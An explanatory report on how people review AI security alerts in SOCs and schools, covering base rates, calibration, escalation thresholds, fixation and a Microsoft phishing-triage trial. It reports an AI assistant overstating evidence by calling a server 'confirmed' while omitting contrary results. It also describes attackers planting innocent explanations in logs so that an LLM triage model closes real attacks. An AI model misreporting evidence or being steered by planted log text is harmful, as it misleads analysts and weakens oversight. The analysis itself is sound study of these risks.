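# Human review of AI alerts in security operations and the risk of fixating on one signal

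## What happens between an AI alert and a security team's response?

An alert is a notice from a detection system that something may be a threat. These systems may monitor computer networks for intruders, search camera footage for guns, scan people at a building's entrance or track aircraft on radar. AI now raises, scores and sorts many of the alerts, and people then decide whether to call for help, cut off access, keep watching or dismiss the alert. Organizations keep people in this role largely to catch the AI's mistakes. How much they can catch depends on what reaches them and what they have the power to change, and both differ a good deal between a computer network and a school.

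### One alert in a security operations center

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that monitors an organization's computer systems and responds to attacks. Its work mostly starts with automated alerts. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, the yearly survey by the training organization SANS Institute, Crowley (2026) asked what triggers a response. Alerts from software on individual computers were the most common answer, cited by 86% of respondents. Automated alerts from the system that collects the organization's logs were cited by 78%, and evidence staff found by actively searching for intruders was cited by 63%.

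In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps in a Security Operations Center* (2026), Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou describe working as entry-level analysts in a university SOC. One of their tickets gives a fair idea of how an alert leads to a response. In November 2025, a sensor recorded a computer exchanging encrypted traffic with an outside server. The traffic matched a known pattern for a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder a hidden way in.

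Many SOCs now place a model between the sensor and the analyst. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, separate the jobs it can do. Filtering removes alerts that are very likely harmless before any analyst sees them, and prioritization ranks what remains. Correlation of alerts links separate alerts that may belong to one attack. The ranking often rests on a confidence score, the number a detection system attaches to an alert to express how likely it is to be right. (How much such a number is worth depends on how rare real attacks are.)

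Alerts that pass the filter wait in a queue for triage, the first sorting of alerts into those to close, investigate or escalate. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a survey by the AI triage vendor Prophet Security, reports an average wait of 55 minutes, plus another 75 minutes for a thorough investigation.

In the university SOC, students do the triage. A tier-1 analyst claims the alert and sees the network addresses at both ends, the time, the type of event and any known traces of an attack. The analyst looks up the outside address in public databases, writes down the findings, and then either closes the alert as a false alarm or passes it up to tier 2. Tier-2 analysts have more access to internal systems and know the network better. They look for connections between events and decide on the response.

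Managers above both tiers review the incident reports and deal with the university's wider IT and security staff. Elsewhere, a dedicated incident lead may take over at this point. Crowley describes response teams inside the SOC, staff who switch into response roles when needed, and separate response groups. The incident lead decides on measures that disrupt other people's work, such as taking a server offline.

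Banstola and colleagues gave the tier-1 work on the backdoor ticket to an AI assistant they had built. It pulled the connection logs, looked up the server on VirusTotal (a service that pools the verdicts of many antivirus engines), traced the traffic to one device and found the device's owner. It reported that the machine was probably compromised and recommended isolating it. In its summary, the assistant called the outside domain a "confirmed" attack server because 17 of 95 engines had flagged it, but omitted that none had flagged the server's numerical address. An analyst who read only the summary, and not the log of steps, would therefore think the evidence was stronger than it was. The researchers present the case as a success, and it may still be one.

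The assistant cut the total time for eight tickets from about 105 minutes to 68, although the researchers timed themselves and not the SOC's regular analysts.

Evidence is lost at each handover in this chain. Tier 1 looks at one ticket, tier 2 looks at the tickets tier 1 escalated, and the manager reads a report. The person whose job is to connect alerts does not normally receive the ones a lower tier has closed.

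### One alert from a camera

Gun detection in schools has fewer steps, and people review pictures instead of logs. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes software from Omnilert, a Virginia company, that searches footage from a school's existing cameras for objects that resemble firearms and estimates the likelihood of a threat. If the estimate reaches a set threshold, the alert goes to Omnilert's own monitoring staff, who may drop it or forward it.

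School safety officials see the alert next. They can receive the video, enlarged images with the suspected weapon highlighted, and the alert's status, and they decide whether to bring in the police. The system can also notify designated police personnel directly. Officers who go to the school work from whatever information the system or a caller has passed on, and they decide on the spot how much force to use. A call can also bypass the alert system, as at Kenwood High School in Maryland in October 2025, where a principal set off an armed police response after officials had cancelled the alert.

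Baltimore County, which includes Kenwood, connected more than 7,000 cameras to the software. According to Matthews, Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software first flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the school district over two years required a call to the police. If both rates held for 10,000 flagged objects, 400 would reach the district and fewer than four would require a call to the police.

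The human reviewers discard nearly everything the software flags. But each alert they receive covers a single object on a single camera, so anyone who wants to know what is happening elsewhere in the building has to check separately.

### What can come of an alert, and what a team can do about it

A detection system can be right or wrong in two ways each:

- A true positive is an alert with a real threat behind it.
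- A false positive is an alert with no threat behind it.
- A true negative is harmless activity that the system or its reviewers correctly leave alone.
- A false negative is a threat that someone or something judged harmless, or that raised no alert at all.

Some alerts do not fit neatly into these categories. Some of the Baltimore alerts involved replica weapons, which a school would want to know about even though no gun was present. Ndichu and colleagues also count separately the alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. If an attack was behind such an alert, the practical result is the same as a false negative.

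Whoever reviews an alert can respond in four broad ways. Escalation passes the alert to people with more authority, skill or force. Containment limits a suspected threat before anyone fully understands it, for example by isolating a computer from the network or locking down a building. Continued watching leaves the alert open while more evidence comes in. Standing down means deciding to end the response and telling everyone involved. A team can, and often should, combine these. For example, a security operations center may isolate one laptop, escalate the case and keep watching the rest of the network.

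### Approving, interrupting and never seeing

People say "a human reviews it" about very different arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person must approve or reject an action before it happens, so nothing happens if that person is asleep or busy. In a second arrangement, the system acts by itself and a person can only interrupt it, so the action goes ahead if that person is unavailable. Some systems also close alerts that no person has seen, so nobody is asked for approval or knows there was anything to interrupt.

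*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes five levels of AI autonomy, from manual to fully autonomous, and argues for matching the level to the complexity and risk of the task. A single product can operate at more than one level. Microsoft's triage agent for its Defender security software starts automatically when a supported type of alert appears. These types include emails that employees report as suspicious, signs of cryptocurrency mining on cloud machines, and password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords against many accounts. The agent closes alerts it classifies as false positives, but leaves the incident open for an analyst if it classifies the alert as malicious.

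The agent records an explanation whether it rates an email as malicious or harmless, and an analyst can change the verdict later. But false alarms are easier to catch than missed attacks. A harmless email wrongly rated as malicious goes to a person who can correct the verdict, while a real attack wrongly rated as harmless leaves the queue, and a person finds it only by going through closed items.

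### How far AI triage has spread

By November 2026, this kind of software was an ordinary commercial product. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* lists Microsoft's Alert Triage Agent and an agent that investigates incidents among those then generally available. Customers set the conditions that trigger automated responses, but their teams must approve high-impact actions.

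Evidence on how many SOCs use such tools comes mainly from surveys backed by vendors. The sponsors of Crowley's survey for SANS included the security company Horizon3.ai. Prophet Security, where Kohgadai directs product marketing, ran its own survey. Crogl, which sells AI agents, commissioned the Ponemon Institute survey that CIO Dive summarizes. Vectra AI (2026), which sells network detection, surveyed 1,450 practitioners and managers. Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* gives that survey's figure for unaddressed alerts.

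| Source | Who paid or sponsored | Respondents | Alerts per day | Alerts not investigated | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowley | Sponsors including Horizon3.ai | 444 | not given | not given | 79% use it, 36% in a defined workflow |
| Kohgadai | Prophet Security | 250 | median about 100, mean near 1,000 | 28% on average | 40% run it, 56% are evaluating or piloting it |
| CIO Dive | Crogl | 649 | 4,330 on average | 63% | 62% have adopted some form |
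| Vectra AI and Techzine | Vectra AI | 1,450 | not given | 63% | 76% say AI handles over 10% of their workload |

The adoption figures appear to conflict because Crowley and Kohgadai asked different questions. Crowley counts an analyst who pastes a log into a chatbot as a user, and Kohgadai probably does not. Crowley's 36% is the better guide to how many SOCs have built AI into their alert handling.

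I would not rely on any single count of alerts per day, because the averages depend heavily on a few very large organizations, as the gap between Kohgadai's median and mean shows.

The claim that a large share of alerts goes unread is harder to dispute, and simple arithmetic supports it. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a paper sponsored by the company TandemTrace, calculates that 4,500 alerts a day at ten minutes each would occupy nearly 94 full-time analysts working without breaks. Most of the unread alerts are surely harmless. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were tied to true attacks. Yet 60% of Kohgadai's respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later turned out to have put customer data at risk, threatened downtime or disrupted the business.

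The share may be falling. *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report* (Kohgadai, 2025) put it at 40% a year earlier. But each survey had a few hundred respondents, and nothing indicates that they were the same people, so the drop could just as well come from the sample. Some teams have also shortened the queue by turning off detection rules; 40% of the 2026 respondents had done so, or said they might, because they lacked the staff to investigate the alerts.

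Among Kohgadai's respondents, 44% let AI recommend actions that a person then carries out, 30% let it carry out low-risk actions alone, and 13% also let it carry out medium-risk ones. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, another vendor's survey, found that 14% allow AI to take remedial action with no human in the loop. Executives may be more optimistic about their AI's autonomy than their staff are. In Darktrace's *Chapter 3*, on security operations, 18% of executives believed that their AI had high autonomy, compared with 9% of threat analysts.

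None of Kohgadai's respondents grants AI full unsupervised autonomy, but only 57% of the teams that use AI require a person to review every verdict before the alert is closed.

### Fixation

A team can read its alerts promptly, with a person approving every step, and still miss the attack. Take an invented freight depot with three guards on the night shift. The camera system flags a man climbing the fence at the north gate, with a score of 91%. One guard drives there, the second follows the man on screen, and the third phones the police. Over the next eight minutes, the south gate's card reader rejects two badges, a door there stays open too long, and then a camera beside it goes dark. All of these alerts appear on the same wall of monitors. The second guard misses the badge alerts because she is still watching the north gate. The third notices the dark camera but assumes that the climber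 has cut a cable, and a loaded truck leaves by the south gate.

Both guards show fixation, which means staying with one signal or one explanation despite evidence that should widen or change the view. She showed the perceptual form, called attentional tunneling, in which a person focuses on one source of information for so long that they miss other important information. He saw the evidence but interpreted it to fit the explanation he already had. If the climber was working with the people in the truck, his climb was a decoy, an event that an attacker stages to draw defenders away from the real target.

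Alert fatigue is a decline in attention to alerts after many false or trivial ones. A fatigued team would have given the climber too little attention, but this team gave him all of its attention. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, including the absence of an alert, without enough checking. It comes from trusting the system too much, but these guards could have become just as absorbed in the climber if a passer-by had phoned to report him.

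## What does a confidence score tell the team, and when is it high enough to escalate?

The night guards at the freight depot acted on a score of 91%. A score like that can be far from the actual chance that the alert is real if real threats are rare at the site, or if nobody has compared past scores with what happened. Even when the score is accurate, whether to act also depends on the harm that a missed threat and a false alarm would each cause.

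### Why most alerts are false even when the detector is good

The base rate is the share of examined events that are real threats. Suppose a system examines a million events and one in 10,000 is a real threat, which makes 100 threats and 999,900 harmless events. If the system raises an alert for 95% of the threats and 1% of the harmless events, the team receives 95 real alerts and 9,999 false ones. The chance that any one alert is real is then 95 in 10,094, or about 0.9%.

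Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any set of numbers. Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate (the share of threats that raise an alert) and f for the false alarm rate (the share of harmless events that raise one). Then:

chance that an alert is real = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this rule to computer security. He imagined a small installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, it could raise a false alarm on only about one harmless record in 100,000 if two thirds of its alarms were to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that by then nobody would care when the alarm went off. (He had no experiments on security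 staff to go by, and relied on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships.)

The false alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate. If the system in the first example caught every threat instead of 95% of them, the chance that an alert is real would rise only from 0.94% to 0.99%. If it raised a tenth as many false alarms, the chance would rise to 8.7%. So teams have a good reason to write exceptions into their detection rules. But an exception narrows the rule permanently, as *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) points out, whereas triage deals only with alerts the rule has already produced. An attack that fits the exception will raise no alert.

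One in 10,000 is close to what researchers have found in practice. The 0.01% figure mentioned earlier comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, in which Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115 million network alerts from the SOC of an American supercomputing center between 2018 and 2022. The figure is a share of alerts, so the example fits best if the AI triage tool reads alerts that other sensors have already raised. That SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. On a day with 100,000, the tool in the example would pass on nine or ten real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Other SOCs may well differ, since this one serves an unusually open research network.

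The base rate also depends on what the team counts as a threat. Yang and colleagues counted an attack as true only if it compromised the system or did damage. At least another 27% of the alerts came from attacks that failed, and 49% from activity that matched a rule but had a legitimate business reason. If failed attacks count as threats, the base rate is about 27%, and 97% of the same detector's alerts are real. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 97% score for "malicious activity" on alerts that have less than a 1% chance of being a successful break-in.

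### What a second alert adds

Several alerts are easier to combine using odds, the chance that a threat is real divided by the chance that it isn't. Each alert multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, d/f, which is 0.95/0.01, or 95, in the example. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, and one alert raises them to 95 to 9,999. A second, independent alert of the same quality multiplies them by 95 again, which brings the chance to about 47%. About 90 of the 95 real threats also set off the second detector, but only about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms do.

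"Independent" here means that a harmless event that has set off the first detector is no more likely than any other harmless event to set off the second. Two cameras that film the same umbrella from similar angles aren't independent, and neither are two network rules that both react to the nightly backup. If 95% of the first detector's false alarms also set off the second, the second alert multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.95, which is one, so the chance stays at 0.9%.

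Partial overlap is probably more common, and even a little of it greatly reduces the chance that two alerts together indicate a real attack. If only 10% of the first detector's false alarms also set off the second, that chance is 8.3% instead of 47%.

A long list of alerts can therefore be weak evidence. In one break-in that Yang and colleagues reconstructed, an attacker took over a database server in November 2021 and used it to try logging in to other machines. Those attempts alone raised 1,069 alerts. A misconfigured script retrying an old password all night could raise about as many, so an analyst should treat the 1,069 as roughly one piece of evidence. The server also raised a few alerts of other kinds, for scanning networks, guessing passwords and using invalid certificates. A broken script would be less likely to do all of that, so those few alerts probably deserve more weight than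 the 1,069 login alerts.

Verdicts from several products can overlap in the same way. In the university SOC's backdoor ticket, the AI assistant relied on the fact that 17 of 95 antivirus engines had flagged a domain. But *ClarAVy* (2025) describes how antivirus companies license engines to one another and copy one another's detections. The count alone therefore doesn't show how many of the 17 verdicts were independent. The paper's tool, which combines antivirus labels, counts related products that give the same label as one vote.

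Asking several AI models for a second opinion has the same weakness. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often ten language models made the same mistakes when they judged answers. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.21. A standard formula turns that into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

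Here k is the number of judges and r is their average correlation. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The overlap was stronger still among the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 in another panel of nine judges, making them equivalent to about two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they had been independent.

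Combining alerts can help a good deal when they really come from different systems. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a company network with 35 kinds of log and 26 types of attack, and measured the share of attacks each method found while raising no more than ten false positives a day. One method keeps a running risk score for each person, device and service. A new signal of weight w changes the risk r to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w), so two signals of 0.5 raise the risk from 0 to 0.75, above the method's alert threshold of 0.7, while one signal raises it only to 0.5.

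The method also discounts signals from rules that fire often. With a steeper discount, it found 49% of attacks within the budget of ten false positives, up from 10%. Letting risk spread between linked identities, such as a laptop and its owner, raised the share of multi-system attacks found from 62% to 81% with the same signals. Canale says these are best cases, because his simulated network logs everything and includes every identity link. On real login records from a single source, his methods found the test attackers' activity within the budget only once.

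### Does 80% mean 80%?

Confidence scores are calibrated when they match outcomes. For example, about 80% of alerts scored 80% should be real. To check calibration, a team takes past alerts with known outcomes, groups them by score, and compares the average score in each group with the share that proved real.

A well-calibrated detector isn't necessarily useful. If one in 10,000 events were malicious, a system that gave every event a score of 0.01% would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help the team decide which event to look at.

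If the scores are off, a team can leave the detector as it is and pass its scores through a correcting curve fitted to past outcomes. Three methods are common:

- Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers.
- Temperature scaling has one adjustable number. It converts the score to the logarithm of its odds, divides by a "temperature" and converts back. A temperature of 2 turns a score of 95% into 81%.
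- Isotonic regression fits a staircase that can rise or stay level but never fall.

None of these methods moves a lower-scored alert above a higher-scored one, so they can't repair a detector that ranks alerts badly.

A language model can state its confidence in words, and that number need not come from any count of outcomes. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) gives the instructions for one AI triage agent, which require the model to match its confidence to the quality of the evidence and lower it when the evidence is sparse or ambiguous. These instructions are sensible, but they don't calibrate the score. In medicine, *ConfTriage* (2026) corrects a language model's stated confidence about lung nodules by Platt or temperature scaling. A security team could do the same if it had enough reliable outcomes to fit the correction.

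Reliable outcomes for calibrating a score are hard to get. *When Benign Is Unverified* (2026) reports an attempt to calibrate a malware detector that examines snapshots of computer memory. The researchers had only eight snapshots for fitting the temperature, which sets how strongly the scores are corrected, and the search stopped at 20, the strongest correction allowed. The corrected scores still did worse on those eight than a constant guess of 50%. Across all 43 snapshots, several labeled harmless scored above 0.9, and one labeled as malware scored 0.009. Some of the labels were in doubt, so labeling errors may explain part of the mismatch.

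A SOC faces a similar problem on a larger scale. If 0.01% of alerts are real attacks, a sample of 10,000 labeled alerts would contain about one, and alerts that nobody investigated have no known outcome. If the team records those as harmless, it will fit its calibration curve to its own guesses.

A score that is well calibrated in one setting can also be badly wrong in another. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves a formula for correcting a score when the base rate changes. The correction divides the score's odds by the old base-rate odds and multiplies the result by the new ones. Suppose a vendor calibrates a model on test data in which half the events are attacks, and the model scores an event at 99%. On a network where one event in 10,000 is an attack, the corrected score is about 1%. The formula assumes that attacks look the same in both settings, as do harmless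 events, and that only their frequency changes.

### How high is high enough?

Suppose the team now has a calibrated chance p that an alert is real. Let C_FN be the cost of missing a threat (a false negative) and C_FP the cost of escalating a false alarm (a false positive). If the team closes the alert, its expected cost is p × C_FN. If it escalates, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Escalating is at least as cheap when:

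(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

Rearranging for p gives the threshold t*, the lowest chance at which the team should escalate:

t* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan derived the general version, and *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives this shorter one. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold t* is 1/11, or about 0.09. So the team should escalate an alert even when there is a 90% chance that it is false. It should still not escalate any alert from the example, because each has a 0.9% chance of being real, about a tenth of the threshold.

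| Evidence about one event | Chance that it is real | Compared with t* = 9.1% |
|---|---|---|
| One alert, and a second detector watching the same event stays silent | 0.05% | below |
| One alert, no second detector | 0.9% | below |
| Two alerts; the second detector shares 95% of the first's false alarms | 0.9% | below |
| Two alerts; the second detector shares 10% of the first's false alarms | 8.3% | just below |
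| Two independent alerts | 47% | well above |

An alert that scores below the escalation threshold doesn't have to be closed for good. The team can keep watching, and a second alert may bring the case over the threshold. Acting on every signal is expensive when intruders are rare, and ignoring signals makes the detector pointless, so *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to them. Waiting can also do harm, which can be severe if the threat is a gun.

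The cost ratio is a judgment, and changing it can reverse the decision. A single alert from the example passes the threshold if a miss is judged more than about 105 times as bad as a false alarm. Many people would put the ratio for a school shooting far above that. But C_FP depends on how the team responds to the false alarm. Checking a second camera takes a guard a minute, while armed officers sent to a school may hurt someone. A team therefore needs a separate threshold for each response, since the same alert can justify checking a camera but not sending armed officers.

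The short formula also assumes that the response to an escalated threat always comes in time to prevent all the harm. The general version uses only the harm that escalation would prevent. If a missed threat does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, and escalating would prevent only half of that harm, the threshold rises from 9% to about 17%.

Products that close alerts automatically also use thresholds, though the cost ratio behind them may be hard to see. In Canale's basic setup, the language model could close any alert it rated benign with a confidence of at least 0.7. If that number were calibrated, the model could be closing alerts with a 30% chance of being real, more than three times the escalation threshold for a ten-to-one cost ratio. A stricter version required 0.9, close to the 91% that ratio implies. But stated confidence is often not calibrated. The language model removed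 90% of the false positives it saw, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks. The stricter version, which also kept the model from closing alerts whose combined risk was already high, recovered only about a third of those attacks.

### Two models of the analyst

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, tested the cost threshold in a simulation published in January 2026. They used UNSW-NB15, a public collection of network traffic with labeled attacks, and trained two standard classifiers on it: a logistic regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. They treated each record in the test data as one alert. They then compared three ways of presenting an alert to an analyst, and gave the simulated analyst a fixed rule for each:

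- The baseline shows only the predicted label. The analyst escalates when the uncorrected score is at least 0.5.
- The "misaligned" display shows the uncorrected score. The analyst escalates only at 0.7 or above.
- The "aligned" display shows a calibrated score with a recommendation based on costs. The analyst escalates at 0.0909 or above.

They counted ten points for each missed attack and one for each false alarm.

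| Classifier | Display | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Baseline | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Misaligned | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

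The aligned display looks much better, and the result held for cost ratios from 5:1 to 20:1. But some of that advantage is built in, because the scoring used the same costs that set the aligned threshold. A rule with that threshold should score best whenever the probabilities are reasonably accurate. The harm from the misaligned display is less consistent than the paper suggests. It increased missed attacks by 37% for the logistic regression, but for the random forest it barely changed the misses and slightly lowered the total cost.

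The aligned display also has a safety rule that treats calibrated scores between 0.45 and 0.55 as uncertain and escalates those alerts. These scores are already far above the escalation threshold of 0.0909, so the rule never escalates any additional alerts.

The bigger problem is the base rate. The test data contain tens of thousands of attacks, so lowering the threshold caught many more attacks per extra false alarm than it could in a live SOC, where attacks are rarer. The simulation also includes no analysts. An analyst may escalate at 0.7, at 0.3, or ignore the score. Chowdhury and Tanvir describe a 40-participant experiment that could test this, but they leave it to future work. Evidence on how real people treat AI verdicts comes from other studies.

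Their simulation also puts no limit on how many alerts a team can read. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi built a mathematical model around that limit in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (September 2026). In this model, three layers of AI-assisted detection together catch 98.4% of attacks and raise a false alarm on 14.3% of harmless events. Analysts review some of the alerts, and the system acts automatically on the rest. Of the alerts they review, analysts confirm 90% of the real ones and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones.

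When analysts review 12% of alerts, the system acts on 97.1% of attacks and 12.6% of harmless events. When they review everything, it acts on 88.5% of attacks and 0.7% of harmless events. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that full human review isn't best for detection, and that the ideal amount lies somewhere in between.

The first conclusion follows directly from the model's assumptions. An analyst can reject an alert but can't find an attack that the detectors missed, so an imperfect analyst must lower detection. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the equations behind these figures, because both rates change linearly with the share of alerts reviewed. For any fixed weighting of the two rates, the best choice is therefore to review either as many alerts as possible or as few as possible.

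Whether 12% review or full review is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how common attacks are. The model assumes that 2% of events are attacks. Out of 10,000 events, moving from 12% review to full review misses about 17 more attacks but prevents about 1,170 mistaken actions. Leaving aside the analysts' time, full review is better unless a missed attack does more harm than about 68 mistaken actions. If only one event in 10,000 were an attack, that threshold would rise to nearly 14,000 mistaken actions.

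The result also depends heavily on what happens to alerts that nobody reads. In the surveys described earlier, many alerts go uninvestigated. If the model ignored unreviewed alerts instead of acting on them, reviewing 12% of alerts would catch only about 11% of attacks, and every additional review would improve detection. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that the balance shifts toward human review if automatic action is unreliable. They chose the analysts' accuracy as an illustration and didn't measure it. Their assumption that the three layers fail independently is also generous.

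### Entrance scanners in Baltimore City

Baltimore City has installed Evolv weapons scanners at the entrances of 27 high schools. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports figures that school officials gave a city committee in January 2026. The scanners process about 14,000 entries each morning, and roughly 30% set off an alert. That is about 4,200 alerts a day, or around 155 per school. Nearly all come from laptops, cans, drink containers and similar items. Officials said the system had detected no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one.

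With a false alarm rate near 30%, an alert can't carry much information. Even if the scanners caught every weapon, an alert would multiply the odds that a student is carrying one by only about 3.3 (1/0.30), compared with 95 in the worked example.

This could still be a reasonable arrangement. The response is usually just a quick look inside a bag, so the threshold for it can be extremely low. But we can't tell from the figures how many weapons the scanners miss. The district's chief of staff suggested that so few weapons were turning up because the system was deterring students from bringing them. That may be right, but the number found would also be close to zero if the scanners, or the staff checking the bags, were missing them.

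Evidence from other places is mixed. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* describes a student in Utica, New York, who in 2022 carried a hunting knife through Evolv scanners and later attacked a classmate with it. It also cites as a success for Evolv a January 2025 arrest after a loaded gun was found in a student's backpack.

### What lies outside the score

A confidence score covers only what the sensor could observe. On January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in the cafeteria within 17 seconds, killing a 16-year-old student and wounding another before killing himself. The school was running Omnilert's gun detection software, which raised no alert. The company told Undark that the location had cameras, but that the student had not shown the gun in view of any that were running the software. It has since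 recommended turning on detection for every suitable camera.

A quoted detection rate of 95% normally assumes that the threat is in front of the sensor. If the software covers half the places where someone might draw a gun, the detection rate for the building is under 48%. Computer networks have similar blind spots. Yang and colleagues found that network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks they examined.

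When threats are rare, a long period without alerts is also poor evidence that a detector works. Axelsson called this the base-rate fallacy in reverse. If one event in 10,000 is a threat, 99.99% of the events that raise no alert would be harmless even if the detector were unplugged. The lack of an alert from a second detector, which lowered the chance to 0.05% in the table, counts as evidence only if that detector could have observed the event.

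The calculations also assume that nobody is choosing which events the sensor records, but an attacker can. In Canale's simulation, attackers wrote innocent explanations into log fields they controlled, and the language model then closed still more of the real attacks. An attacker can also study when people stop taking alarms seriously. Axelsson repeats advice to burglars, from a 1948 source, to get past an alarm during normal working hours, when staff are used to false alarms.

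A decoy makes a correct alert useful to the attacker. At the freight depot, the 91% may have been well calibrated, because there was a man on the fence. But it was a score for the north gate and gave the guards no information about the south gate. When the third guard blamed the climber for the dark camera, he was in effect treating it as an alert with the same cause as the first, which would add no new evidence. The rejected badges, the open door and the dark camera were each weak evidence of a break-in at the south gate. Yet if each had multiplied the odds by only five, the three together would have multiplied them by 125, provided they didn't share a cause such as a failing power supply.

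## Does human review catch the AI's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of an AI's mistakes, but seeing the AI's verdict can make them catch fewer. In Microsoft's trial of its own email triage agent, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the threats it had wrongly cleared, while analysts who worked without the agent missed 17%. Microsoft's researcher concluded that people shouldn't review the emails the agent clears.

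### Microsoft's trial of its own agent

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested the version of Microsoft's triage agent that handles the suspicious emails employees report. Bono, who works for Microsoft, recruited 167 professional security analysts from outside the company. Each had to sort 25 real emails into malicious and harmless. He assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

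- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The "Aware" group (56) saw the emails the agent had flagged first, then the ones it had cleared. Each came with the agent's verdict and a short explanation. Bono told this group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless ones were correct.
- The "Blind" group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but didn't know that an AI had sorted them.

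The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails Bono was using, so he planted some. To create a missed threat, he changed the agent's verdict on a malicious email to harmless and attached an explanation that suited a harmless email. For example, a fake message from Microsoft 365 could come with the explanation for a real one. He created false alarms in a similar way. Each queue held 23 emails with correct verdicts (four malicious and 19 harmless), one missed threat and one false alarm. These proportions match an agent that catches 80% of threats and is right in 80% of its malicious verdicts, close to Microsoft's internal measurements.

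| Agent's decision | Analysts' judgment | Aware | Control | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged a real threat | Malicious (correct) | 88% | 82% | No |
| Cleared a harmless email | Harmless (correct) | 86% | 65% | Yes |
| Flagged a harmless email | Malicious (wrong) | 54% | 48% | No |
| Cleared a real threat | Harmless (wrong) | 46% | 17% | Yes |

Each analyst saw only one wrongly cleared threat, so 46% is about 26 of the 56 Aware analysts, and 17% is about nine of the 52 in the control group. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but the verdicts may not explain all of it. The Aware group always saw the wrongly cleared threat late, in a long run of harmless emails, while the control group could see it anywhere in the queue. The Blind group's results would help separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono doesn't report how that group did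 on the planted mistakes.

He concludes that the analysts did not accept the agent's verdicts that an email was malicious without checking them. The Aware group spent 53% more time on each malicious email than the control group, but more than half of its members still confirmed the planted false alarm. Because each analyst saw only one false alarm, the data would also fit an increase of more than 20 percentage points in wrongly confirmed false alarms. The trial is therefore weak evidence that these verdicts had no effect.

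Bono calculated that analysts who read only the emails the agent flags would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group if the agent made no mistakes. They would find 3.1 times as many if the agent were 80% accurate and a fifth of all emails were malicious. In both cases, about 83% of the gain would come from skipping the emails the agent cleared. The experiment did not test this directly, because the Aware group read all 25 emails.

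With an error-free agent, the share of threats caught rises from 79% to 88%. With an agent that catches 80% of threats, it falls from 79% to 70%, because analysts also dismiss some of the real threats the agent flagged. Bono says the productivity gains come without a loss of protection, since the fall was not statistically significant after he adjusted for the analysts' experience. But a trial of this size could easily fail to detect a loss of several percentage points.

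### Should anyone read the emails the agent clears?

Bono supports Microsoft's design, in which the agent closes emails it classifies as harmless without showing them to an analyst. He argues that analysts who see that the agent classified an email as harmless usually agree, so asking them to read it takes time and adds little.

Suppose employees report 1,000 emails and 120 are malicious, about the same proportion as in Microsoft's sample. An agent with 80% accuracy flags 120 emails, of which 96 are threats and 24 are harmless. It clears the other 880, including 24 threats, which Microsoft's design closes without anyone seeing them.

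Applying the trial's error rates and reading times to the 880 cleared emails gives:

| Who reads the cleared emails | Threats recovered | Threats still missed | Harmless emails wrongly flagged | Analysts' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 24 | 0 | none |
| Analysts who see the verdict | 13 | 11 | 120 | 26 hours |
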